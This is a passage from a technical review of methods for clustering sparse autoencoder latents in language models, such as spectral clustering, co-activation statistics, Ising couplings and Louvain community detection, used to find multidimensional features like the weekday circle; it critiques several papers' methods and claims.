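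This sum is small when strongly linked latents have similar numbers. If the graph consists of separate pieces, one can give all latents in a piece the same number and the sum is exactly zero. If weak edges connect the pieces, the best assignments are still nearly constant within each piece. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are these best assignments. (Most implementations first rescale the Laplacian so that latents with many strong edges don't dominate. The same eigenvectors are then the leading ones, those with the largest eigenvalues, of the rescaled weight matrix.)

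The researcher chooses the number of clusters, $K$. The algorithm takes $K$ of these eigenvectors and uses them to give each latent $K$ coordinates. It then runs k-means on the resulting points. K-means starts with $K$ centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

Engels and colleagues ran this clustering on the roughly 25,000 latents of an SAE that Joseph Bloom had published for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They set the number of clusters to 1,000, an average of 25 latents each. The method needs this number in advance and assigns every latent to a cluster, even those that resemble no others in the dictionary. A cluster can therefore contain a few latents that belong together and several that don't.

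At least one independent attempt with 1,000 spectral clusters failed. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* describes a search through a pre-trained SAE for GPT-2 that found neither a weekday nor a month cluster. The author suspects the sample of one million tokens or the choice of SAE. A bad sample could not have changed the clusters, which depend only on the decoder vectors, but it could have hidden a weekday cluster, because the author looked for one in the texts on which the latents fired most strongly. A different SAE might well have different weekday latents, but using a pre-trained SAE can't be the problem in itself, since Engels and colleagues also found their GPT-2 circles with one.

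### Two circles and a problem with signs

Before searching language models, Engels and colleagues tested spectral clustering on data whose structure they knew. The data were points in 10 dimensions, half on a circle in the plane of the first two coordinates and half on a circle in the plane of the third and fourth. They trained an SAE with 64 latents on these points, and every latent that ever fired lay almost exactly in one plane or the other. Spectral clustering with two clusters sorted the latents perfectly by plane, and the reconstructions from each cluster alone almost exactly recovered the original circles.

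This test was easy because the two planes were exactly perpendicular and the algorithm received the correct number of clusters. Each point also lay on only one of the circles, so the reconstruction did not have to remove any contribution from the other.

Even so, it's hard to explain why the clustering worked if the paper's description is taken at face value. Engels and colleagues say they used "pairwise angular similarities" as the similarity matrix. By the usual definition given above, every latent in one plane has a similarity of 0.5 to every latent in the other. Within a full ring, the similarities range from 1 down to 0 and also average 0.5. A latent in a ring of ten has an average similarity of 0.44 to the other nine, lower than its similarity to the latents in the unrelated plane.

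The eigenvectors show the same problem. In the rescaled weight matrix for two dense rings of equal size, the eigenvector that assigns the same number to every latent has an eigenvalue of 1, and the one that separates the two planes has an eigenvalue of 0. Four eigenvectors that divide a ring into halves rank between these two, with an eigenvalue of 0.20. An algorithm that uses the two leading eigenvectors would therefore split a ring and leave the planes mixed.

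Some other ways of measuring similarity would separate them:

| Similarity | Average within a dense ring | Between perpendicular planes |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0 |
| Angular | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cosine, with negative values set to zero | 0.32 | 0 |
| Absolute value of the cosine | 0.64 | 0 |
| Angular, between lines instead of directions | 0.50 | 0 |

The last measure treats opposite vectors as identical, so it runs from 1 for parallel vectors to 0 for perpendicular ones. Plain cosine similarity fails because positive and negative values cancel within a ring, leaving each latent with a total weight of about zero. The paper's pseudocode computes cosine similarity, and the paper gives no formula for angular similarity. The perfect result suggests that the computation ignored signs, removed negative values or kept only nearby pairs, but the paper doesn't specify which.

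Ignoring the sign of the cosine makes sense if the aim is to find subspaces, because $d$ and $-d$ span the same line. It also puts the ring of five in one cluster. Latents two steps apart in that ring have a cosine of -0.81, which passes a threshold of 0.5 in absolute value, and these pairs link all five latents. A ring of four still splits into two pairs of opposite latents, because the pairs are perpendicular.

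The search in GPT-2 could have worked even with signed similarities. For nearly perpendicular pairs, which are the great majority in a large dictionary, angular similarity is almost exactly $0.5 + c_{ij}/\pi$. The leading eigenvectors of a matrix of these similarities mostly reproduce the 768 coordinates of the decoder vectors, rescaled, so k-means groups the vectors roughly by position. K-means is good at finding compact groups around a centre. A set of weekday latents with a strong shared direction is such a group, but a ring around the origin isn't, because all such rings have the same centre. If the search used signed similarities, the shared direction may be the main reason the weekday latents ended up together.

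### UMAP and HDBSCAN

Another approach combines two general-purpose tools, UMAP and HDBSCAN. UMAP represents high-dimensional data in a few dimensions. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in the smaller space so that linked points are close together and others are further apart.

HDBSCAN then looks for dense regions. In outline:

1. For each point, measure the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance, which is small in dense regions.
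2. Define the distance between two points as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes isolated points away from everything else.
3. Link points at every distance threshold, from loose to strict, and record how the connected components split. Ignore any split that only sheds a few points, fewer than a chosen minimum cluster size.
4. Keep the clusters that persist over the widest range of thresholds, and label all remaining points as noise.

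Like the threshold graph, HDBSCAN can follow a chain of neighbouring latents around a ring. It doesn't need a single threshold or a fixed number of clusters, and it is less likely to merge clusters joined by a thin bridge, because the points in the bridge have large core distances. But the researcher has to choose $m$ and the minimum cluster size. If most latents have no close neighbours, HDBSCAN will label most of the dictionary as noise, and this may include a ring with few latents. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so it can split a ring open or make a loose group look dense. A cluster in its output therefore needs checking against the original decoder vectors.

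Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, used UMAP on an image model, InceptionV1, and judged the groups by eye instead of with HDBSCAN. Image models have families of latents that detect the same pattern at different orientations, such as curves, and these resemble a ring of latents in a language model. Gorton trained a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several activations at once. In this case they were the activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of an image. Each decoder vector consists of 32 blocks, one per version, and rotating or mirroring the image corresponds to rearranging the blocks. To compare two latents, Gorton tried every such rearrangement and kept the highest cosine:

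$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\ \cos\big(d_i,\ g(d_j)\big)$$

where $g$ stands for one of the 32 rearrangements. Two curve detectors with different orientations can then have a similarity near 1 even if their ordinary cosine is low, so all members of the family resemble one another directly and the cluster doesn't need a chain. The resulting map showed distinct clusters that largely matched families already known from earlier research. The same procedure with plain cosine on a standard SAE showed structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

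These maps differ in both the trained network and the similarity measure, so comparing them can't show how much the better measure contributed. The measure also requires the researcher to know the relevant transformations in advance. That is reasonable for rotated images, but the point of clustering a language model's latents is to find features like the weekday circle without such knowledge.

### Are the clusters nearly perpendicular?

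Engels and colleagues argue that their threshold graph, besides grouping similar latents, produces clusters that span approximately $T$-orthogonal subspaces "by construction". Two subspaces are $T$-orthogonal if no unit vector in one has an absolute cosine similarity above $T$ with any unit vector in the other. This property would fit well with their version of superposition, which expects features to occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces.

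Their reason is that latents in different clusters all have cosines below the threshold. This is true of the threshold graph, but it isn't enough to establish the claim. *Geometry of Features Learned by Language Models* repeats the claim for a different reason, that all the vectors within a cluster have cosines above the threshold. That is false for any ring of more than a few latents, and even if it were true, it would not determine the angle between two clusters.

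Two clusters can span overlapping subspaces even when every latent in one has a low cosine similarity with every latent in the other. Suppose an SAE has separate latents for "Monday" and "monday", and for "Paris" and "paris". In each pair, the two decoder vectors lie 25 degrees on either side of a central direction, one for Monday and one for Paris. The two central directions are perpendicular, and both pairs differ along the same third direction, for capitalisation, which is perpendicular to both. The cosine is 0.64 within each pair and 0.18 or -0.18 between pairs, so a threshold of 0.5 gives two clusters. But subtracting one vector from the other in either pair gives the capitalisation direction, so the planes spanned by the two clusters share a line, and the largest cosine between vectors in the two planes is 1.

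Engels and colleagues prove a bound in an appendix that might seem to fill this gap. If two groups have at most $r$ vectors each, and every pair of vectors, within a group or between the groups, has an absolute cosine of at most $\delta$, then the cosine between any two unit vectors from the two spans is at most

$$\frac{\delta r}{1 - \delta r}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and two vectors per group, the denominator is zero. With more vectors it is negative, and the proof no longer applies. To guarantee even a value of 0.5 for clusters of ten latents, $\delta$ would have to be 0.033. The proof also assumes that the vectors within each group are nearly perpendicular to one another, whereas the clustering groups vectors that point in similar directions. The paper instead uses the bound to estimate how many multidimensional features can fit into an activation space, where the vectors can be chosen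 freely.

The sign of the cosine causes another problem. Deleting all edges below 0.5 also deletes strongly negative ones, such as -0.9, so two latents that point in exactly opposite directions can end up in different clusters. The spans of those clusters then share a line. Using absolute values would fix this problem but not the one in the capitalisation example.

The nearest-neighbour graph used for Mistral 7B doesn't limit the cosine between latents in different clusters, so the argument's starting assumption fails there. Two latents with a cosine of 0.8 can be in different clusters if each has two closer neighbours. Spectral clustering doesn't limit the cosine either, since it divides the dictionary into as many clusters as the researcher requests.

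Most pairs of clusters are probably close to perpendicular simply because the space is so large. For two random ten-dimensional subspaces of Mistral 7B's 4,096-dimensional space, the largest cosine between a vector in one and a vector in the other is about 0.1. But some Mistral clusters contain as many as 1,000 latents, and for two random 1,000-dimensional subspaces the largest cosine would be about 0.86.

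The smallest angle between the spans of two clusters is easy to compute. Its cosine is the largest singular value of the matrix of dot products between an orthonormal basis for one span and an orthonormal basis for the other. The clustering algorithm doesn't guarantee small cosines, so finding them would be some evidence for the theory that features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. Large cosines would mean that reconstructions from one cluster may contain part of another feature.

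### Features that direction cannot reveal

The most serious problem with clustering by direction is that two perpendicular latents can span a feature's plane, and no similarity threshold distinguishes them from two unrelated latents.

The theorem by Bhalla and colleagues strengthens this objection, since its guarantee for a two-dimensional feature requires every absolute cosine in the dictionary to be below 1/3. In such a dictionary, a threshold of 0.5 would delete every edge in the graph, so no latents would be grouped together.

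This may be less of a problem in practice, because the SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution, and neighbouring latents in a diluted group tend to have similar directions. But this depends on SAEs continuing to represent features inefficiently, so clustering by direction could become less useful if researchers train SAEs that capture manifolds better.

All the algorithms described here also put each latent in at most one cluster, although features can share latents. For example, a latent that fires on both weekdays and months in written dates belongs with both groups. A threshold graph may merge the two groups because they share this latent, while k-means must assign it to one of them. The group that loses it still spans the same candidate plane if it has enough other latents, but the reconstructed points will be wrong wherever the missing latent should have fired, which can leave a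 dent in the circle. If the feature had only two latents, losing one reduces the plane to a line.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) gives the method some support beyond the sparsity argument. It compares five measures of how latents fire together and reports that groups of latents that do so also tend to have decoder vectors pointing in similar directions. However, this holds at a coarse scale, for groups such as latents that all fire on computer code, which are far broader than a weekday circle.

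Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in two models by grouping latents by direction, so the approach works for some features. They don't know how many it misses, and they say a weak clustering method is one possible reason they found so few. They propose setting each edge between two latents to the larger of their cosine similarity and their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of inputs that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. Perpendicular latents could then stay in the same cluster if they fired together often enough.

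## Grouping latents by how they fire together

If an SAE represents a feature with latents whose decoder vectors are perpendicular, comparing those vectors won't show that the latents belong together, but comparing when they fire might. To check, a researcher runs a large sample of text through the language model and the SAE and records which latents fire on each token. The result depends on the sample as well as the SAE.

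### Measures of co-activation

Suppose that two latents, $i$ and $j$, each fire on 100 out of 10,000 tokens, and that they fire together on 40. The common measures of co-activation all start from a two-by-two table of counts:

| | $j$ fires | $j$ does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ fires | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| $i$ does not fire | 60 | 9,840 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In the formulas below, $n_{11}$ is the number of tokens on which latents $i$ and $j$ both fire, $n_{10}$ is the number on which only $i$ fires, $n_{01}$ is the number on which only $j$ fires, and $n_{00}$ is the number on which neither fires. Of the $N$ tokens, latent $i$ fires on $n_i$ and latent $j$ fires on $n_j$.

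The conditional probability of $j$ given $i$, $n_{11}/n_i$, is the share of $i$'s firings on which $j$ also fires. Here it is 0.40 in both directions, but the two directions can differ. For example, a latent for days of the week might fire every time a Monday latent fires, while the Monday latent fires on only one in seven of the general latent's firings.

Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. It is the same in both directions. In this example it is 40/160, or 0.25.

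Neither measure considers how often the latents would fire together by chance. Two independent latents with these firing rates would do so on about one token in the sample, since 1% of 1% of 10,000 is 1. The phi coefficient corrects for this:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j\,(N-n_i)(N-n_j)}}$$

It equals the Pearson correlation between the two firing records, written as zeros and ones. It is 0 when the overlap is at chance level, and 0.39 in the example.

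Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected joint firings, $\ln\big(N n_{11}/(n_i n_j)\big)$. The latents in the example fire together 40 times as often as expected by chance, so their PMI is $\ln 40$, or 3.69.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) averages the same kind of logarithm over all four cells of the table, so the tokens on which only one latent fires, or neither does, also count. It then divides by the entropies $H_i$ and $H_j$, which measure how unpredictable each latent's firing is:

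$$\mathrm{NMI}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H_i H_j}} \sum_{a,b \in \{0,1\}} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of tokens in cell $(a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if the corresponding latent fires and 0 if it doesn't. NMI is 0 if the latents fire independently and 1 if knowing whether either one fires is enough to tell whether the other does. In the example, it is 0.23.

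The next table repeats the calculation for latents with the same firing rates but fewer joint firings.

| Measure | 40 joint firings | 1 joint firing (chance) | No joint firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Jaccard | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.39 | 0 | -0.01 |
| PMI | 3.69 | 0 | minus infinity |
| NMI | 0.23 | 0 | 0.002 |

If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens but never together, their phi is about -0.01, close to the 0 expected if they were independent. For two latents that both fire at a rate $p$, phi cannot fall below $-p/(1-p)$, so it can never be strongly negative for rare latents. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, zero joint firings wouldn't even be surprising, because independent latents would also never fire together about 37% of the time. A sample of a million tokens would show that the latents aren't independent, since independent latents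 would fire together about 100 times. But phi would still be about -0.01, because it depends only on proportions. A threshold on phi therefore can't link the latents of a shattered feature, however much text the researcher uses.

PMI is sensitive to exclusion, but it also gives coincidences too high a score. If two latents fire five times each and fire together once, their PMI is $\ln 400$, or 5.99, well above that of the pair with 40 joint firings.

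NMI has no sign, so a high value can mean that two latents tend to fire together or that they tend not to. For example, NMI is 1 for two latents that each fire on half of all tokens and never on the same one. Grouping only latents that fire together therefore requires removing pairs with a negative association first. *ISBC* (2026) does this in a study of text embeddings in which every coordinate is either on or off. It clusters coordinates from several embedding models by NMI and leaves out every negatively associated pair.

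### Two sources of false matches

Bhalla and colleagues point out that latents can fire together without representing the same feature. Some latents fire on nearly everything, and some represent different concepts that tend to occur in the same texts.

Suppose one latent fires on 9,000 of the 10,000 tokens. It will also fire on about 90% of the tokens where any independent latent fires, so its conditional probability given that latent is about 0.90. The Jaccard similarity of the two is close to zero if the other latent is rare, but 0.82 if the other latent also fires on 9,000 tokens. Phi, PMI and NMI are zero in both cases because they correct for the firing rates.

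These corrections don't help when two concepts share a context. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 tokens belong to email headers. One latent fires on a fifth of them because they contain dates, another fires on a fifth because they contain names, and neither fires anywhere else. Within the headers, the two are independent. Each fires on 100 tokens, and they fire together on 20, which is 20 times as often as chance predicts over the whole sample and gives a phi of 0.19 and a PMI of 3.0. The statistical dependence is real, but it comes from the headers and doesn't mean that dates and names form one feature.

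### Clusters by document and by token

Whether shared context is a problem depends on the researcher's goal. *The Geometry of Concepts*, by Yuxiao Li and colleagues, looks for it deliberately. They ran an SAE with about 16,000 latents, from layer 12 of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, on 50,000 documents. An average of 41 latents fire on each token. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired with a strength above 1 within the same block of 256 tokens, even if on different tokens.

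They then applied spectral clustering to the latents, using five measures of similarity: Jaccard, phi, the Dice score, the overlap coefficient and the simple matching coefficient. The Dice score and the overlap coefficient are closely related to the measures above. The Dice score is twice the number of joint firings divided by the sum of both latents' firings, and the overlap coefficient is the larger of the two conditional probabilities. The simple matching coefficient is the share of blocks on which the latents agree, including blocks on which neither fires. It barely distinguishes between pairs of rare latents. In the table above, it would be 0.99 for the pair with 40 joint firings and 0.98 for the pair with none.

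With two clusters, one contained latents that fire mainly on code and mathematics, and the other contained latents that fire on English text. With three, the English latents split into a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures.

To test whether these groups also occupy separate regions of activation space, Li and colleagues compared them with clusters based on cosine similarity and trained a classifier to predict a latent's group from its decoder vector. Phi gave the best agreement in both tests, at 954 standard deviations above chance in the first and 74 in the second. These figures rule out coincidence, but with 16,000 latents even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from zero. An appendix reports that pairs of latents with more similar decoder vectors also tend to have a higher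 phi, more clearly in layer 12 than in layer 0. This suggests that the two kinds of clustering often agree on close neighbours as well as on broad topics.

Block size also matters for curved features. A latent for Monday and one for Tuesday may never fire on the same token, but both will fire within 256 tokens in a timetable or a diary. Counting by block therefore makes the mutually exclusive latents of a shattered feature co-occur, which phi can detect. It also makes false matches more likely, because every concept that a timetable mentions will seem related to weekdays.

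Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for smaller groups and found that most latents are independent, but a small fraction form clusters whose members fire together more often than chance predicts. Their paper *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, which studies SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, reports that these clusters map out interpretable subspaces and are most noticeable in small SAEs. Clarke (2024) gives the days of the week and the position within a URL as examples in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*. Some of these subspaces make sense only when the latents are viewed as a group.

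The weekday example is encouraging because Engels and colleagues had already found weekdays in GPT-2 using only decoder vectors. But the clusters may not all be multidimensional features in the strict sense. In some, the latents act compositionally, each supplying part of a meaning. For example, one latent might represent the day and another whether a space comes before the word. If the two vary independently, the subspace is separable, so it isn't irreducible. In other clusters, the latents resolve ambiguity. A word with two possible meanings might activate a latent for each, with strengths that depend on the context. The points would then lie between two directions, which is interpretable but not necessarily a curve.

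### The Ising method

Bhalla and colleagues wanted a measure that removes both kinds of false match and also detects exclusion. They chose the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists later used for groups of nerve cells that fire together. It describes the whole pattern of firings at once instead of taking one pair at a time. Their search has five steps:

1. Reduce every latent to a binary value: $s_i = +1$ if latent $i$ fires on an input and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't.
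2. Fit a model of how likely each pattern of firings is, with one number $h_i$ per latent, the field, and one number $J_{ij}$ per pair, the coupling.
3. Choose the strength of a penalty that keeps weak couplings out of the model.
4. Treat the absolute values $|J_{ij}|$ as edge weights in a similarity graph and divide the graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm.
5. For each community, check whether a few principal components account for most of the variation in its latents' strengths.

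The model in the second step assigns to a pattern $s$ the probability

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes all probabilities add up to 1. Of all distributions that match the observed firing rates and the observed rates of joint firing, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about how the latents depend on one another.

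The fields account for how often each latent fires. A latent that fires on nearly everything gets a large field and weak couplings, which prevents the first kind of false match. The couplings measure how two latents depend on each other when the other latents are held fixed, which can prevent the second. In the email example, suppose the dictionary also has a latent that fires on every token of a header. Given whether this latent fires, the date latent provides no further information about the name latent, so the coupling between them is zero even though their phi is 0.19.

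This works only if the SAE has a latent for the shared context, or several that represent it together. If the latents don't indicate that a token belongs to an email header, the model can't control for that context, and the coupling between dates and names will be positive.

For normally distributed data, statisticians get the same kind of information from the inverse covariance matrix. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this would be unreliable for SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs and never negative.

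### Fitting the couplings

Fitting the model directly is impossible for a dictionary of any useful size. The constant $Z$ is a sum over every possible pattern of firings, and 512 latents have more than $10^{154}$ of them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore maximise the pseudo-likelihood, which replaces the probability of the whole pattern with the probability of each latent's state given all the others:

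$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{the rest}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2h_i - 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}s_j\big)}$$

The constant $Z$ cancels out of this expression. For each latent, the fit is a logistic regression that predicts whether it fires from whether each of the other latents fires. Separate regressions would give each pair of latents two slightly different couplings, so the fitting procedure uses their average throughout.

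With one coupling for every pair, the model could easily fit accidents of the sample. The penalty reduces this risk, and Bhalla and colleagues set its strength with the extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC), following an existing procedure called IsingFit. For a latent with $q$ nonzero couplings, the criterion is

$$\mathrm{EBIC} = -2\ln L + q\ln n + 2\gamma\,q\ln(m-1)$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the latent's observed firings, $n$ is the number of inputs, $m$ is the number of latents and $\gamma$ is set to 0.5. Lower is better. With 512 latents and a million inputs, each additional coupling adds about 20 to the criterion, so it is worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 10. The last term makes the criterion stricter for larger dictionaries, in which more pairs can look related by accident.

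In theory, a coupling is zero exactly when the two latents are independent given all the others. This result assumes that every pattern of firings has some chance of occurring. A TopK SAE violates this assumption because it cannot have more than $k$ active latents. Each latent that fires takes one of the $k$ places, so even unrelated latents are slightly less likely to fire together. The effect is probably small when $k$ is 64 and there are tens of thousands of latents, but a TopK SAE's couplings can only approximately indicate conditional independence. Real text may also contain dependencies among three or more latents that no set of pairwise couplings can reproduce.

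### The sign of a coupling

A positive coupling between two latents means that, with all other latents held fixed, each is more likely to fire when the other does, and a negative coupling means that each is less likely to. When latent $j$ goes from not firing to firing, the odds that latent $i$ fires are multiplied by $e^{4J_{ij}}$, where $J_{ij}$ is their coupling. For example, a coupling of 0.25 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a coupling of -0.5 divides them by 7.4.

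If the dictionary had only two latents, the coupling would be

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{n_{11}n_{00}}{n_{10}n_{01}}$$

The pair with 40 joint firings has a coupling of 1.17. With no joint firings, the formula gives minus infinity, which the penalty prevents in practice. A common alternative is to add half a firing to each cell of the table, which gives a coupling of -0.18 for a pair with no joint firings in 10,000 tokens. For a million tokens with the same proportions, the coupling is -1.33, which is larger in magnitude than the positive coupling. Phi is -0.01 in both samples. Couplings can therefore become strongly negative for rare latents once there is enough text to establish that they exclude each other.

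Holding other latents fixed also helps distinguish exclusion between latents in the same feature from exclusion between unrelated latents. Suppose a general weekday latent fires on 700 tokens, and the Monday and Tuesday latents each fire on a different 100 of these. Over the whole sample, the expected overlap between the Monday and Tuesday latents by chance is one token. But within the 700 weekday tokens it is 14, so the lack of any overlap is clear evidence of exclusion. A Monday latent and a Korean-text latent also never fire together, but the Korean latent is unlikely to fire on any English weekday token.

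The couplings within a group are positive in capture, negative in shattering and mixed in dilution. Bhalla and colleagues summarise the signs in a group $G$ by their average, the signed cohesion:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{2}{|G|(|G|-1)}\sum_{a<b} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ab})$$

A group counts as captured if it has about as many latents as its manifold's subspace has dimensions and $\rho$ is above a positive threshold. A much larger group counts as shattered if $\rho$ is strongly negative, and as diluted if $\rho$ is near zero. In a ring of twelve latents that each cover a quarter of a circle, each latent overlaps with four others and excludes seven. If the couplings are positive between overlapping latents and negative between latents that exclude each other, $\rho$ is (4 - 7)/11, or about -0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the ring counts as diluted.

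### Louvain and Leiden

Clustering uses the absolute values of the couplings because a strong negative coupling can be as good a sign of a shared manifold as a strong positive one. The Louvain algorithm looks for a division of the graph with high modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2W}\sum_{i,j}\Big(w_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2W}\Big)\,\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between latents $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of latent $i$'s edges, $W$ is the total weight of all edges, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if both latents are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The fraction $k_ik_j/2W$ is the expected weight between the two latents if the edges were placed at random. Modularity is high when communities contain more edge weight than random placement would give.

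Louvain starts with every latent in a community of its own. It moves one latent at a time into whichever neighbouring community increases $Q$ the most, until no move increases $Q$. Then it treats each community as a single node and repeats the procedure. The researcher doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. Louvain can leave a community disconnected, so Leiden, a later algorithm, adds a step that guarantees every community is connected.

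In a large graph, the expected weight between any two latents is tiny, so modularity favours keeping a ring together even if only neighbouring latents share edges. It also favours merging small groups. Merging two groups increases modularity if the edge weight between them exceeds $K_1K_2/2W$, where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the groups' total edge weights and $W$ is the total weight of the graph. If $W$ is one million, two groups with total weights of 50 would merge over a single edge heavier than 0.00125. The penalty on couplings helps because it can remove such edges completely.

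Before the Ising method, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) applied both algorithms to SAE latents from successive layers of a model, using Jaccard similarity as one of several edge weights. Many communities were simple chains in which one latent per layer responded to the same tokens. In the more complex communities, latents from the same layer also had similar decoder vectors, although the clustering had not used those vectors.

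The spectrum check in step five is needed because communities are not always clearly defined. Bhalla and colleagues expect clear communities from captured and shattered manifolds but not from diluted ones, so the method is weakest in the case that seems most common in language models. They describe recovering manifolds from a trained SAE as "possible but unreliable".

The check can miss a multidimensional feature if a researcher applies it to the latents' strengths, as the paper describes. Suppose ten latents divide a circle among themselves so that exactly one fires at each point. Their strengths then vary equally in nine independent directions, so no small set of components accounts for most of the variation. The decoder vectors still lie in one plane, so the same check on the reconstructed activations would show two large components and no others.

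### Results on synthetic data

On the benchmark with 48 known manifolds, the couplings formed distinct blocks that matched the true manifolds at sparsity budgets of about 8 to 16. The blocks were weaker at lower budgets and split into pieces at higher ones. When Bhalla and colleagues reconstructed points from the recovered groups, all eight types of shape were recognisable, including the tori and the Möbius strips. The evidence is mainly visual, consisting of a map of the couplings and plots of the shapes.

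The benchmark doesn't test the main reason for preferring couplings to simpler measures. Because its manifolds appear independently and equally often, neither kind of false match is likely, and phi might have recovered the same groups wherever the latents overlapped.

### A comparison of five measures

Bhalla and colleagues also compared five measures of similarity between latents on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B: cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, conditional probability of firing, Pearson correlation of the firing strengths, PMI and Ising couplings. They used labelled texts to select the three most important latents for each of the colour, weekday and temperature manifolds, then computed each measure for every pair of these nine latents. A good measure should give high values within each group of three and low values between groups.

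Couplings and conditional probability separated the groups most clearly, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation did not separate them. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that which manifold a latent belongs to depends on when it fires, not on where its decoder vector points.

Nine latents are too few to support such a broad conclusion. Only 9 of the 36 pairs are within a group, and the researchers needed labels to find the latents, so the comparison doesn't show that any of the measures could pick them out from the tens of thousands of others in the dictionary. The test was particularly easy for conditional probability, because its main weakness is that it matches everything with latents that fire all the time, and a selection of latents specific to colours, weekdays and temperature is unlikely to include any of those.

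The selection may also have disadvantaged cosine similarity. If Bhalla and colleagues chose these nine latents one at a time, as in their test of capture, the procedure would have avoided latents with similar directions, because a second latent close to the first explains little more, even if it belongs to the same ring. Engels and colleagues found their weekday clusters by cosine similarity, and the finer-scale result in *The Geometry of Concepts* also suggests that direction and firing are related.

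The poor result for Pearson correlation doesn't apply to phi, because the comparison used firing strengths and phi uses only whether a latent fired. For example, two latents that capture a circle with strengths $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$ fire together at nearly every point, but their strengths have zero correlation over the whole circle.

Bhalla and colleagues ran the full Ising search without labels on an SAE with 32,768 latents. It recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate communities, along with a manifold for scientific uncertainty that they hadn't known about. This is better evidence for couplings than the comparison of nine latents, but there is no matching search with conditional probability or phi, so it is unclear whether the simpler measures would have done as well.

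### Clusters of topics and behaviours

Two applications from 2026 use simpler measures than couplings and look for something other than curved features. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict what a language model would learn from a preference dataset, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one for each prompt. They clustered an SAE's latents, about 65,000 in total, because individual latents were too specific for this.

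Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues recorded whether each latent fired anywhere in a sample of text, computed the NMI of every pair and kept the top 1% of pairs as edges. They then ran the Leiden algorithm on this graph and discarded communities with fewer than four latents, which left 814 clusters. One of them covers Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship. They predicted from the dataset how much each cluster's activity would change in training, and the predictions explained 90% of the variance in the observed changes.

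The latents that make up a weekday circle would probably not form their own cluster in this graph. If all 65,000 latents took part, the top 1% of pairs would be about 21 million edges, or 655 per latent on average. In a circle of ten weekday latents, each has at most nine edges to the others. If these latents have close to the average number of edges, nearly all of their edges lead to latents for other things that appear in texts about dates and schedules. The interactive tool built on the clusters also hides those with fewer than ten latents by default. This is sensible for finding broad behaviours, but it would hide a group of seven latents, one for each day.

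In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) clustered the latents of an SAE for a model that plans a car's path from a camera image. With only 384 latents and about 106,000 scenes, they could easily compare every pair. They first removed latents that fired on fewer than 0.5% of scenes, which is too few for a reliable estimate, and latents that fired on more than 50%, which is a simple way to exclude those that fire on nearly everything. This left 258 latents. They then linked every pair with a phi coefficient of at least 0.35 and took the connected components with at least three latents as clusters.

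This produced four clusters, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 latents. One fires most strongly in scenes where the car is turning left, one where it is turning right, one where it is driving straight slowly or standing still, and one where it is driving straight fast. When Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active cluster, they recovered the intended route (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy. As a check, they clustered the latents again by maximising modularity, without a threshold, and 94.3% of the latents fell into the corresponding group.

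Recovering the route is less surprising than it looks in the figure, because the model receives the intended route as input. The two clusters for driving straight ahead matter more for the search for curved features. Speed is continuous, so a model could well represent it along a curve, with different latents for different speeds. But latents for low and high speeds rarely fire on the same scene, and the graph keeps only positive correlations. If the model has such a curve, this clustering has split it between the two clusters.

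## How thresholds, cluster counts and dictionary size change the result

Every clustering method has at least one setting the researcher must choose, such as a threshold or the number of clusters. Dictionary size is another choice, though often whoever trained the SAE has already made it. Clustering can find a feature like the weekday circle at one setting and miss it at another.

### The threshold test on Mistral 7B

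Engels and colleagues found their weekday cluster in Mistral 7B with a threshold of 0.5 and two neighbours per latent. To see how much these settings mattered, they repeated the clustering with other thresholds and numbers of neighbours. In each run, they looked for the cluster whose set of latents had the highest Jaccard similarity to that of the original weekday cluster.

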